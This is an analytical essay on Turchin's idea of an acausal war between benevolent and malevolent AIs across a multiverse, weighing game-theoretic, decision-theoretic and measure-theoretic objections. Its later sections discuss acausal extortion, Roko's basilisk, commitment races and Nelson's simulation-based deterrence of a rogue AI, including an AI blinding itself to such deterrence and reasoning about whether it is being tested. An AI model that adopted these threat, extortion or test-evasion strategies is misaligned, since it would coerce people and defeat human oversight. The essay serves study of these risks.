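The difference comes from diminishing returns. A thousandth of the malevolent AI's resources would already give the victim an even chance of pain, and the rest only raises this to 99.9 per cent. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game with the same pattern. Two players divide limited budgets among several battlefields, and each wins a share of a battlefield's value equal to its share of the resources there. Each extra unit a player puts on the same battlefield gains less than the one before.

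Liu and colleagues cite a 1958 result for games in which both players agree on each battlefield's value. In the only stable pair of plans, both players divide their budgets in proportion to those values. If every mind counts equally, both sides should therefore spread their resources evenly. An AI that wants as much suffering as possible has no reason to choose the single-victim attack, which would suit an AI that wants to be nearly certain of tormenting somebody.

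Even that AI would probably fail on Turchin's premises. Under his memory criterion, painful and relieved copies in every part of the multiverse continue the same person, so their measure has to be pooled. Suppose many malevolent AIs each choose a victim independently from the same billion minds, and the benevolent side has a million times their combined resources.

| Malevolent AIs | Benevolent resources per mind, compared with one malevolent AI's total | Painful share for a mind that one AI chooses |
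|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

In the last case, each mind is chosen by one malevolent AI on average. Some minds attract several, but even ten AIs would give a mind only a 1 in 100,000 chance of pain. The more kinds of mind there are to choose from, the more AIs it takes for the attacks to average out. The attack stops working once there are many more than one malevolent AI for every million kinds of mind. If everything possible exists, there is no limit on the number of malevolent AIs, so Turchin may be conceding more than he needs to.

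A single AI's choice can average out too. Under the many-worlds interpretation, an AI that uses a quantum device to pick its victim will pick different minds in different branches. If it chooses among a billion minds, each is the victim in branches that hold a billionth of the total weight. Across all branches, each mind has a one in a million chance of pain, the same as if the AI had spread its resources evenly.

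### Can malevolent AIs agree on a victim in secret?

Malevolent AIs could avoid this averaging if they all chose the same victim. They can't exchange messages, so each would have to work out the choice by reasoning. Turchin argues that benevolent AIs could follow the same reasoning and identify the victim, because an acausal deal is inherently open.

If the benevolent AIs did discover it, they could defend her with a small share of their resources. Suppose the malevolent AIs together devote one unit of resources to her and the benevolent side has a million. The benevolent side could cut her chance of pain to about 0.1 per cent by moving 1,000 units to her, a thousandth of its total. Liu and colleagues mention a version of the Blotto game in which the weaker player can openly commit resources to one battlefield before the stronger player decides whether to contest it. A malevolent coalition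 with a predictable victim would be in the weaker player's position, and its opponent could easily spare the resources to respond.

The benevolent AIs need a fairly short list of candidates, though they don't have to be completely certain who the victim is. If they narrow the list to 1,000, they can give each candidate 1,000 units and hold the real victim's chance of pain to 0.1 per cent, but this uses everything they have. With a million candidates, each gets one unit, and the real victim has a 50 per cent chance of pain.

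Malevolent AIs could therefore succeed if they shared a fact that benevolent AIs couldn't find out. For example, if they all came from the same faulty program, they might be able to use some detail of its code to choose a victim. A benevolent AI could reconstruct many such programs, but it would need to know which ones were common enough to matter, and it might end up with a very long list of candidates.

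The malevolent AIs have a similar difficulty, because each has to be confident that the others share the program and will use the same detail in the same way. If they choose different details, they choose different victims, and their attacks average out again. Turchin's claim holds if benevolent AIs know at least as much about malevolent AIs as those AIs know about one another. With more computing power, they may well know that much, but the openness of acausal reasoning doesn't guarantee it.

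All these calculations assume that the two sides respond to each other. It is a separate question whether AIs that never interact can do this.

### The cost of winning

Turchin expects benevolent AIs to win only if they turn most of the available matter into computers in every universe where they exist. Much of this effort would only cancel out the malevolent AIs' effort. In the single-victim example, the painful share depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources, so the victim's prospects would be the same if both sides used a hundredth as much.

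All this computing would displace alien civilisations, some of which might have built benevolent AIs, so the victors could be removing future allies as well as future victims.

The rescuers could also cause the suffering they were meant to prevent. Turchin cites Yudkowsky's warning to be very careful with any plan that is close to an s-risk in the space of possible designs. The rescue is very close to one, since a machine that finds minds to save is almost the same as one that finds minds to torture. An AI could also misunderstand benevolence. Turchin compares this to an AI that fills the universe with pictures of smiling faces when its makers wanted happy people.

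Finally, Turchin admits that benevolent AIs may lose. If the figures in the two-state model were reversed, with 1,000 capture copies for each happy moment and 0.001 rescue copies for each painful one, every mind would spend 99.9 per cent of its time in pain. That would include people whose world had never contained a malevolent AI.

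## Is such a conflict well defined?

The figures for an acausal war depend on treating it as a game in which each side responds to the other. Defining a game requires specifying the players, their possible acts, the payoffs from each combination of acts, the order of moves (or that everyone chooses at once), and what each player believes about the others.

The players and acts are fairly easy to specify. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats each disconnected universe as one player, whose "type" is the values and abilities of whoever is in charge of that universe. In Turchin's war, the types are benevolent and malevolent AIs, and an act is a choice of which successor moments to create and how many. Members of a coalition can't give one another orders, so the coalition is not a single player. Treutlein assumes that the number of players is finite and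 warns that infinitely many players, with an endless range of values, might raise new kinds of problems.

### What is each side trying to get?

Suppose Anna and Tom are both happy, and each has one happy successor in their own world. A malevolent AI can make capture copies of one of them, and a benevolent AI can guard one of them by making additional happy successors. Anna's mind is simpler, so each AI has the resources to make either 12 copies of Anna or ten of Tom.

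If both AIs simply count moments, the benevolent AI wants the number of happy moments minus the number of painful ones to be as high as possible, and the malevolent AI wants it to be as low as possible. The four possible results are:

| Happy minus painful moments | Malevolent AI attacks Anna | Malevolent AI attacks Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Benevolent AI guards Anna** | 2 | 4 |
| **Benevolent AI guards Tom** | 0 | 2 |

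The benevolent AI does 2 better by guarding Anna, whichever person the malevolent AI attacks. The malevolent AI likewise does 2 better by attacking Anna, whatever the benevolent AI does. Their interests are completely opposed, but neither has any reason to think about the other.

Treutlein calls payoffs of this kind additively separable. Player i's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all n players:

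u_i = u_i1(a_1) + u_i2(a_2) + … + u_in(a_n)

Here a_j is what player j does, and u_ij is how much player i values it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. Treutlein proves that when payoffs are separable and depend only on the players' types, there is essentially one such equilibrium, in which everyone pursues their own values in their own universe and ignores everyone else. Total utilitarians have separable payoffs, but people who care about average wellbeing across the multiverse do not.

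The AIs might instead care about Anna's and Tom's chances of staying happy, which depend on shares of measure. If both AIs choose Anna, she has 13 happy successors and 12 painful ones, so by Turchin's rule her chance of staying happy is 13/25, or 0.52. Tom is certain to stay happy, so the expected number of people who stay happy is 1.52.

| Expected number who stay happy | Malevolent AI attacks Anna | Malevolent AI attacks Tom |
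|---|---|---|
| **Benevolent AI guards Anna** | 1.52 | 1.09 |
| **Benevolent AI guards Tom** | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The benevolent AI should now guard whoever is under attack, and the malevolent AI should attack whoever is unguarded. This is a real contest, because whatever the two choose, one of them would have done better by choosing differently. It would remain a contest if the AIs could divide their copies between Anna and Tom, because each AI's best division would depend on the other's.

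Caring about shares creates a contest only if the AIs could put the resources they use for one mind to another use. If Anna were the only mind and they had no other use for their computing power, they wouldn't have to predict each other. Each would make as many copies of her as it could, since another copy always increases its share.

If only the benevolent AI cares about shares, the problem is one-sided. The malevolent AI counts moments and always attacks Anna, so the benevolent AI just has to work this out and guard her.

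Whether the benevolent AI cares about shares depends on its theory of value. A total view counts moments, whereas Turchin's case for the rescue relies on the sufferer's prospects. If a programmer reversed a sign in an AI that valued people's prospects, the resulting malevolent AI would care about shares too. An AI that merely wanted as much suffering as possible would count moments, so it would have no reason to capture happy people if it could create new victims with fewer resources.

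Separable payoffs still leave room for trade if the players' goals differ but aren't exactly opposed. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to have either of two value systems. A player can produce 3 units of value for their own system and none for the other, or 2 units for each. With one other player, everyone expects 4.5 units if both pursue only their own values and 4 if both compromise. With ten other players, the figures are 18 and 22, so everyone gains if all compromise. Each player could still gain one more unit by pursuing only their own values, so the compromise is stable only if the players think their choices are linked.

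An AI could also try to change another AI's choice by threatening to do something harmful that it would otherwise have no reason to do. Treutlein shows that bargaining based on threats can lead to a worse result than the equilibrium in which everyone ignores everyone else. Two AIs with exactly opposed payoffs, however, have nothing to trade, because whatever one gains the other loses.

### Does anyone move first?

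In the conflict Turchin describes, malevolent AIs steal minds from paradise and benevolent AIs regain them, but the two sides don't have to take turns. The mind experiences these events in order, since a capture copy remembers paradise and the next rescue copy remembers being captured. But under Turchin's memory criterion, an AI could make the rescue copy before the capture copy, as long as the rescue copy has the right memories.

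There may be no fact about which AI acted first. Guth's *Eternal inflation and its implications* describes a theory in which space keeps expanding rapidly and produces new "pocket universes" forever. No signal can pass from the start of one pocket universe to the start of another, so observers who are moving differently can disagree about which formed first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* distinguishes game trees, which show the players' moves step by step, from matrices, which show the outcomes of their combined choices, as the tables above do. Turchin's account of the war resembles a tree, but physics provides no order for its branches.

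Turchin instead places the steps of the rescue in "logical time", an idea from Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, imagines how the game would continue, sees that she would lose, and moves another piece instead. The imagined game never took place, but her actual move depends on it, so it comes before that move in logical time.

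Demski makes this more precise by imagining a program that proves every theorem in some order, such as from the shortest proof to the longest. A fact's place in logical time is the point at which the program proves it. An agent that predicts another agent tries to be later in this order than the agent it predicts. If two agents try to predict each other, each tries to be later than the other.

The exchange of captures and rescues could then take place entirely within each AI's reasoning. A malevolent AI works out what it would do if nobody resisted. A benevolent AI works out how to respond to that plan, a more thorough malevolent AI works out how to respond to the response, and so on. Each AI eventually stops thinking and makes its copies. The AI that reasoned further has an advantage if it correctly identified the plan its opponent carried out.

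Demski presents logical time as an informal aid to thinking and advises readers not to take it too seriously. One AI might order facts by the length of their proofs and another by how quickly its own program could calculate them. They could then disagree about whose plan came first, and logical time provides no neutral way to settle the dispute. A commenter on Demski's post asks when agents would have any incentive to use compatible notions of logical time.

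The conflict is simpler to analyse if each AI chooses a complete policy once, without seeing the other's choice. The policy specifies how many successors to make for every kind of moment. The conflict is then a matrix game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a matrix game with two players, finitely many options and exactly opposed payoffs always has a solution if the players can choose at random. If the benevolent AI guards Anna with a probability of 51 per cent and Tom with a probability of 49 per cent, an average of 1.30 of the two will stay happy, whichever person the malevolent AI attacks.

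### Predicting a predictor

Without randomness, the two AIs can reason in circles. The benevolent AI expects an attack on Anna, because the malevolent AI has the resources to make more copies of her, and decides to guard her. The malevolent AI predicts this and decides to attack Tom instead. The benevolent AI predicts that and guards Tom, so the malevolent AI goes back to Anna. Simulating each other doesn't solve the problem, because each AI's complete simulation of its opponent would have to include the opponent's simulation of it, which would include another simulation of the opponent, and so on without end.

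Choosing at random avoids this problem only if the AI knows the payoffs. Critch's proof-searching programs don't help, because they rely on an opponent that is willing to cooperate, and this opponent benefits from surprise.

Under EDT, how well the benevolent AI does depends on how the two AIs believe their choices are correlated, which the payoff table doesn't show. Treutlein uses the idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which the players share beliefs about these correlations and each player's choice is the best one given what it indicates about the others' choices. Applied to Anna and Tom, the definition allows an outcome in which both AIs choose Anna, and another in which the benevolent AI guards Anna while the malevolent AI attacks Tom.

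As Treutlein points out, what an AI should expect of others may depend on how it has committed itself to respond to them. It therefore can't simply find out what the correlations are and then choose. This dependence gives each side a reason to commit early.

Each AI also needs beliefs about which opponents exist. Treutlein's model has finitely many types, and everyone starts from the same probabilities and knows that everyone else does. Treutlein is unsure how much would still hold without this assumption. Turchin makes a similar assumption, that everyone knows malevolent AIs are very rare.

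But the list of possible opponents has no obvious end. One malevolent AI might torture people only if a benevolent AI tried to rescue them. Another might make ten capture copies for every rescue copy, and a third might stop torturing its victims once the rescues began. If everything possible exists, all of these AIs exist, and a benevolent AI has to decide how much weight to give each.

For an AI that counts moments, the possibility of another AI that would punish a rescue can be cancelled out by an equally likely possibility of one that would reward it. Suppose the first AI is considering making ten rescue copies. One possible AI would react by making ten extra painful successors, and another, equally likely, would make ten extra relieved ones. If the first AI gives a painful moment and a happy one equal and opposite values, the two reactions add nothing on average.

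They don't cancel if the AI cares about the sufferer's chance of relief. Suppose she has one painful successor in her own world:

| Reaction to the ten rescue copies | Relieved successors | Painful successors | Chance of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Ten more painful successors | 10 | 11 | 0.48 |
| Ten more relieved successors | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Both, because both AIs exist | 20 | 11 | 0.65 |

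The hostile reaction lowers her chance of relief much more than the helpful one raises it, because her chance was already high. Her average chance is 0.71 if only one of the AIs exists and each is equally likely, and 0.65 if both exist. Either way, she is worse off than if nobody reacted.

The possibilities may not be equally likely either. Developers usually try to build benevolent AIs, so two AIs whose goals differ only in sign need not be equally common, even though they are easy to describe together. Turchin claims that benevolent AIs have millions of times more measure, which implies that the two sides do not balance.

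### Dividing infinity by infinity

Even if the AIs have clear payoffs and beliefs, a contest over shares of measure needs a way to calculate the shares. In an infinite multiverse, both sides make infinitely many copies, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value.

Guth illustrates the problem by asking what fraction of whole numbers are odd. If someone lists them in the usual order, the fraction approaches a half. But the list could go 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Every number still appears exactly once, yet the fraction of odd numbers approaches two-thirds. *Parallel Universes* gives the example of a word processor sorting the numbers alphabetically. The list then begins 1, 10, 100, 1000, and almost all the numbers in it are even.

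Copies of minds can be rearranged in the same way. If a list contains a million rescue copies for each capture copy, the benevolent side has the advantage Turchin assumes. But reordering the same copies, without adding or removing any, could give a million capture copies for each rescue copy.

An AI that counts moments can avoid some of this difficulty by considering only the difference it makes. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Meacham imagines infinitely many babies who each have candy and a wellbeing of 2. If a thief takes one baby's candy, that baby's wellbeing falls to 1. Total wellbeing is infinite with or without the theft, but the theft is wrong because the difference it makes is a loss of one unit. This method requires a natural way to match the babies in one outcome with those in the other. With a suitable match for the minds it creates, an AI could likewise judge that adding 1,000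 happy lives is an improvement even if infinitely many already exist.

An AI that cares about each side's share of the copies can't use this solution, because when both sides have infinitely many copies, adding 1,000 rescue copies leaves the ratio unchanged under any reasonable way of calculating it. Infinity therefore causes the most problems for payoffs that depend on shares, which are the ones that make the war a contest.

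EDT offers a partial answer. *On infinite ethics* points out that in an infinite universe, one agent's decision can be evidence of infinitely many decisions like it. Infinitely many extra rescues might be enough to change the ratio, but the AI still needs a rule for measuring that change.

### How should the copies be weighted?

The most natural rule is to count each side's copies inside a sphere and let the sphere grow. If both kinds of AI are spread evenly enough through a single infinite space, the ratio between the two counts settles at the same value wherever the sphere is centred. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* discusses a similar way of comparing infinite worlds, called expansionism, which ranks one world above another if it contains more value within every large enough region of space and time, from any starting point.

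Observers moving at different speeds disagree about the time between two events, and so about which events fall inside a region. This means they could disagree about which world is better. Wilkinson proposes a revised method that gives the same answer for all observers. But a sphere can't grow from one universe into another if the distance between them is undefined, and *Parallel Universes* finds no obviously natural way to order observers in disconnected universes.

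Whether one counts by time or by person can also matter. *On infinite ethics* describes an endless line of immortal people who all start out happy. On day 1 the first person becomes sad forever, on day 2 the second does, and so on. On any given day, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are sad, but every person has a finite number of happy days followed by infinitely many sad ones.

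A malevolent AI that captured one more person each day and never lost any would produce this pattern. The benevolent side would be winning every day, but everyone would eventually end up in hell. *On infinite ethics* favours counting by person, and Turchin's concern with what each sufferer can expect also supports this.

Cosmologists have also tried counting everything up to a certain time and then moving that time further into the future. In one version that Guth describes, the number of pocket universes grows by a factor of about e^(10^37) every second, so almost all the universes at any moment are extremely young. It would then be overwhelmingly unlikely that our universe contained a civilisation even one second more advanced than ours. Guth takes this as a sign that the method of counting is wrong.

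This way of counting would be disastrous for the rescue. If a superintelligence takes even one second longer to appear in a universe than a person on fire does, the burning people would outnumber the rescue copies by an unimaginable factor. In a contest between AIs, the kind that could arise a second sooner would have an advantage far greater than a million to one.

Other time limits have different faults. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) mentions that some imply that observers formed by random fluctuations vastly outnumber ordinary ones. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) discusses an argument that the limit never disappears, because some fraction of observers are still alive when it arrives, however late that is. If a sufferer reached the limit before her rescue copies existed, the copies would not count.

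Quantum weights avoid the problem when space is finite. The weights of all the branches add up to one, so it makes sense to say, for example, that benevolent AIs control a thousand times as much weight as malevolent ones. But if every branch contains an infinite space, the problem returns within each branch.

One could also give more weight to universes with simpler descriptions, for example by halving a universe's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. A ratio of a million to one then corresponds to a difference of only about 20 bits. It isn't clear that universes with malevolent AIs need even 20 more bits than those with benevolent ones, especially if the AIs differ by a single sign. *Parallel Universes* notes that the length of a description also depends on how one translates universes into strings of bits. A different translation could easily change this difference by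 more than 20 bits and reverse the ratio.

Physicists can reject a weighting that makes false predictions about what people observe. *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) reports that many reasonable-looking orders fail this test, and describes the problem as still open. But passing the test would not determine who wins the war, because two weightings could agree about everything astronomers see and still disagree about the ratio of rescue copies to capture copies, which no one can observe.

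The two sides might even weight universes differently. Suppose benevolent AIs control one group of universes and malevolent AIs control the rest. If each side gives 90 per cent of the total weight to the universes it controls, both will conclude that they are winning.

### When is the war well defined?

The conflict is most clearly defined when there are finitely many AIs, each can make a known number of copies, and the range of possible opponents is limited. At least one side cares about shares of measure and has to choose between several uses for its computing power. Both sides choose complete policies simultaneously, and they agree about how likely each kind of opponent is and how much each copy counts. If their interests are also exactly opposed, von Neumann's minimax theorem determines how well each side can do.

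An infinite universe can still come close to this if it is a single connected space in which both kinds of AI are spread evenly. The AIs would compare the average number of copies of each kind in very large regions. No single AI could change the ratio of these averages on its own, so each would have to treat its policy as evidence of what infinitely many similar AIs do.

Turchin's multiverse, which contains everything possible, does not meet these conditions. The two-state model still shows how much time a mind would spend in pain for given numbers of rescue and capture copies. But there are no correct numbers to put into it until someone justifies a weighting for disconnected universes.

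## Could one AI threaten another that it cannot reach?

An AI that can't harm another AI directly could still extract concessions by threatening minds the other cares about. It wouldn't have to win the contest over copies if it could convince a benevolent AI that giving in was better than resisting.

### Threats and offers

Suppose for simplicity that two AIs can talk. One wants paperclips and tells the other, a benevolent AI, that it will torture 1,000 people unless the benevolent AI makes some. Whether this is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, which is what the paperclip AI would have done if it had expected no response. If it would have left the people alone, it is making a threat. If it would have tortured them anyway, perhaps for an experiment, it is offering to spare them in return for paperclips.

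A benevolent AI has reason to refuse threats but not offers. Others gain nothing by threatening an AI that they can predict will refuse, so fewer people suffer. But if they can predict that it will also refuse offers to stop what they were already doing, they have no reason to stop.

A reward can also amount to a threat. Turchin imagines a future AI that gives $2 million to everyone who helped to create it and $1 million to everyone else, and notes that a large enough gap would in effect punish those who didn't help. The extra million is simply a reward if the AI would otherwise have given everyone $1 million, but if it would otherwise have given everyone $2 million, it is threatening to withhold half of that from people who don't help.

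An extortionist could try to shift the baseline by rewriting its own goals so that it enjoys torture, and then offering to stop. To detect this, a benevolent AI would need to know whether the other AI would have rewritten its goals if it had expected no response. It can't check the other AI's history across disconnected universes, so it can only estimate how many torturers started out as extortionists.

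### What an acausal threat needs

If the AIs can't talk, the target has to work out the threat by modelling the threatener in enough detail to know what it wants and what it will do if it doesn't get that. An AI that has never thought about the paperclip AI therefore can't give in to its threats.

The threatener, for its part, has to be able to tell whether the target would yield, although it will never see the paperclips. If it tortured people whatever the target did, yielding would save nobody. Under EDT, a target that would lose c by yielding, and that counts the torture as a loss of h, should yield only if

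h × [P(torture | I refuse) − P(torture | I yield)] > c

This condition is the same as the one for cooperation, except that harm replaces help, so the better the threatener predicts the target, the more reason the target has to yield.

The threatener also needs a reason to carry out the threat. Once the target has refused, torture uses computing power and produces no paperclips. A human blackmailer might follow through to protect a reputation, but an AI has no reputation with a target that can't observe it. An AI following CDT wouldn't carry out the threat, and a target that could predict this would refuse. The threatener therefore has to bind itself in advance, or follow UDT and carry out the threat because that policy looked best before it knew the target's answer.

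### Torture as a bargaining chip

The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) describes how a benevolent AI might come to meet all three conditions. In its scenario, people living in a utopia in 2050 ask their benevolent AI to simulate alternative histories. In half of the simulations, an AI that wants only paperclips destroys the Earth.

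The researchers studying this AI find that it expects civilisations like theirs to be simulating it, and that it is addressing them. It says it will one day be powerful enough to simulate them in turn, and will torture them if they haven't made enough paperclips. Switching off the simulation wouldn't help, because similar AIs exist elsewhere. The researchers read its code, see that it would carry out the threat, and start making paperclips. Its demands then grow until humanity agrees to die out and leave all its matter for paperclips.

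The researchers are vulnerable because they simulated the AI in detail and learned what it would do, and their response to this knowledge made the threat worth making. The story also shows why giving in to one threat may not prevent others. An AI that yields to the paperclip AI would presumably yield to AIs with different demands, and a multiverse that contains everything possible has endlessly many of them.

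If Turchin's rescue works, a benevolent AI can also refuse the demand and rescue the hostages. The hostages could then expect relief almost at once, so the threat loses most of its force. But rescue takes a lot of computing power, and an extortionist could demand less than the rescue would use. If the rescue would take ten units of computing power and the extortionist demands nine, giving in takes less, at least if nobody else is watching.

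### Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using simulations to protect humanity from a rogue AI, meaning one that has escaped human control and doesn't care about people. In his example, either a friendly AI or a rogue AI appears in 2040. The rogue AI wants to calculate some number to 400 decimal places and would turn the whole Earth into a computer to do it.

Nelson would publicly promise now that if the friendly AI appears, he will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations, and run the copy until it decides whether to destroy humanity. He will let the copy finish its calculation if it spares humanity, and switch it off before then if it doesn't. A real rogue AI that has read the promise can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, so it may decide to spare people to be safe.

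Nelson's early blog posts, collected with *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), include a simple model of this choice. Taking over the world without regard for people is worth 1 to the AI, and taking over while leaving them reasonably free is worth 0.999. If the AI has probability s of being in the simulation, disregarding people is worth 1 − s on average, because it gets nothing for doing so in the simulation. It should therefore leave people reasonably free if s is above 0.001.

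Turchin arrives at a similar result. He suggests that an AI should give at least a 50 per cent probability to being in a simulation, 10 per cent to the simulation being a test of its behaviour if so, and 10 per cent to such a test being about how it treats its creators. Multiplied together, these give a 0.5 per cent chance that the AI is being tested on how it treats its creators. Looking after humanity would take less than a millionth of a powerful AI's resources, so the risk is at least 5,000 times the share of resources needed. The figures are guesses, but the risk would still be larger than that share even if they were much too high.

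By the baseline test, Nelson's original plan is closer to an offer than a threat. He promises that an AI that spares humanity in one world will get its number calculated in the other, where the friendly AI wins. The number would never be calculated there without the promise, so a copy that is switched off loses nothing it would otherwise have had. Turchin's version is a threat, because he asks benevolent AIs to punish the copies severely as well as switch them off.

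Nelson himself listed many of the plan's weak points. In 2007 he mentioned that the AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or that its makers might program it to assume its world was real. It might also make many copies of itself to improve its odds of being real, much as Dr. Evil could fill his battlestation with brains in vats. Nelson thought the plan was unlikely to succeed, but that the stakes were high enough to justify trying. He also guessed that Elga, who argues that Dr. Evil should surrender, wouldn't do so in Dr. Evil's place.

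Nelson's later list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), adds problems on the human side. Survivors might not bother to run the simulations, or might run them in a token way that technically kept the promise. They might decide that creating such an AI was unethical, or too dangerous because it could escape. The AI might also have a policy of ignoring or retaliating against anything it regarded as coercion.

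Donald Hobson raised a different objection to Turchin's version. If a rogue AI cares only about the real world, nothing it does in a simulation matters to it, so it will act as if it is real even if it thinks it probably isn't. Nelson's example avoids this objection because its AI wants to calculate a number, which it can do just as well inside a simulation. The objection still applies to an AI that wants real paperclips, because simulated ones are of no use to it.

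Turchin replies that another advanced AI might be observing the rogue AI in the real world and would refuse to deal with it later if it had been ruthless, or that the rogue AI's creators might be testing it before they release a copy. Both are good reasons for caution, but they depend on someone who can affect the AI or its copies, so they don't support the acausal argument.

A rogue AI could also rewrite itself, before it looked at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand such promises. Whether it gains by this depends on how the friendly AI responds. If the friendly AI still simulates and switches off AIs that have blinded themselves in this way, blinding is worth 1 − s, the same as ruthlessness, and the rogue AI gains only if s is below 0.001. But if the friendly AI sees that such an AI can't be influenced and so doesn't simulate it, s falls to zero and the rogue AI gains by blinding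 itself. Each side would therefore like to settle its own policy before the other does.

### Punishing malevolent AIs

Turchin hopes the same method would work against torturers. In the discussion of *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, he suggests that benevolent AIs could simulate malevolent ones and punish any that torture people. Malevolent AIs would know they were going to lose, and there would be fewer of them.

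A critic answered that possible AIs have too many different goals for any general strategy of deterrence to make sense, at least without much more theory than anyone has developed. Switching off an AI punishes it only if it wants to keep running or has something left to finish. Turchin replied that a benevolent AI could predict the main types of AI by simulating the worlds where they are likely to arise, and that people could announce the policy now and leave the details to the benevolent AI.

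Predicting what an AI wants helps to deter it if it tortures people to get something else. Someone who knows that an extortionist wants paperclips, for example, knows that it would hate to lose them. Prediction doesn't help much against an AI whose goal is suffering itself. If such an AI cares about suffering everywhere, a painful punishment gives it some of what it wants, even if the one in pain is its own copy. A benevolent AI could punish it by creating happy minds instead, but the benevolent AI wants to do that anyway. If two AIs want exactly opposite things, each is already doing whatever hurts the other most, so neither has anything left to threaten.

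Punishment also can't change how often people build malevolent AIs by accident, because a programmer who mistypes a plus sign isn't responding to incentives. At best, deterrence would lead some existing AIs to torture less, which would still be worthwhile.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal threat is aimed at humans. In 2010 Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggested that an otherwise benevolent future AI might punish everyone who had known it could exist and hadn't worked to create it. The AI can't influence the past, but people who expected the punishment might start helping now. Others named the idea after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with a look, because if Roko was right, people became targets by learning about the idea.

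Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the forum, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. He didn't think the argument worked, but he worried about distressed readers and that some variant might work. His main reply was that a friendly AI would have no incentive to punish anyone once it existed, since punishment couldn't make it exist any sooner. He also argued that this kind of blackmail requires knowledge of the future agent that people don't have.

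The second reply holds however clever the AI is, because it depends on what the people being threatened can predict. They can imagine an AI that punishes people who didn't help it, but they can as easily imagine one that punishes those who did, and they can't predict what any particular AI would do. The AI therefore has almost no influence over them and little to gain by making the threat.

Turchin adds that the idea failed in practice. Many people have heard of it, but hardly any have changed their plans, just as most people do little about the certainty of their own death. An AI that knew this would see that the threat didn't work. He also points out that the arrangement constrains the AI more than it constrains people, because it fails if the AI has any reason not to carry out the punishment.

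### Refusing to reward threats

Yudkowsky uses a game to illustrate a policy for dealing with unfair demands. Two players have $10 to split. The first demands a share, and if the second refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair, and the first demands $6. If the second player always accepts unfair demands, the first has a reason to demand $9. But if the second always refuses them, both players get nothing even when the first honestly has a different idea of fairness.

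Yudkowsky would accept the demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5. The same rule covers larger demands:

| Demand | Accept slightly less often than | Average for the player who demands | Average for the player who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | (always accept) | $5.00 | $5.00 |
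| $6 | 83% | just under $5.00 | about $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | just under $5.00 | about $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% | just under $5.00 | about $0.56 |

When an extortionist threatens torture, its fair share is nothing, because it would have got nothing without the threat. Suppose it gains g if the target yields and spends k on torture if the target refuses. If the target yields with probability p, the threat pays when

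p × g > (1 − p) × k

With g = 10 and k = 1, this means any p above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Torture in a simulation might use very little of a superintelligence's resources, so a benevolent AI would have to refuse almost every time.

The same calculation applies to a whole population of targets. If more than 9 per cent of benevolent AIs yield and the extortionist can't tell which, it profits by threatening them all, and the people whom the refusing AIs care about suffer as a result. An extortionist that is good at predicting which AIs will refuse will leave those AIs alone. Refusal gives no protection against an AI that wants to torture people anyway, or one that has already committed itself to carrying out its threats.

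Yudkowsky wouldn't threaten the other player in return. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* recommends a harsher policy, in which a civilisation commits never to concede and to harm an aggressor half as much as the aggressor harms it.

### Racing to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake.

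If such an agent learns that the other player has irrevocably demanded $9, it takes the remaining $1. But if it has already bound itself to refuse less than $5, and the other player learns this before making a demand, the other player asks for $5. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can commit by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

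"Before" refers to the order in which each agent learns things, so agents can race to commit first even if they have no shared clock and are in separate universes. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit early, because other agents may be predicting an AI's thoughts. The AI therefore can't bluff, and the longer it thinks, the more it risks learning about a commitment to which it will then submit.

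Commitments are dangerous when both sides make them in ignorance of each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but have different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Suppose the first AI can gain any amount x up to 10, which leaves the second with 10 − x/2. The Nash solution gives the first AI 10 and the second 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If the first AI insists on 10 and the second on 6.7, each sees the other as a bully it has committed to fight.

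Kokotajlo argues that even an AI that becomes superintelligent may commit before it can foresee this, because the race pushes AIs to commit while they are still young and know little, even though all of them would benefit from waiting. People seldom ruin themselves over threats, but they can't bind themselves for life, as an AI could by altering its code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. If it is, a benevolent AI could end up in fights across the multiverse, and its makers might wish they had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

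Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. In his example, a player who accepts a demand for $6 with a probability just under 5/6 gives the other player no reason to rush to commit to that demand. Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably cope, but doubts that the first powerful AIs will be that rational. Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky says he doesn't either.

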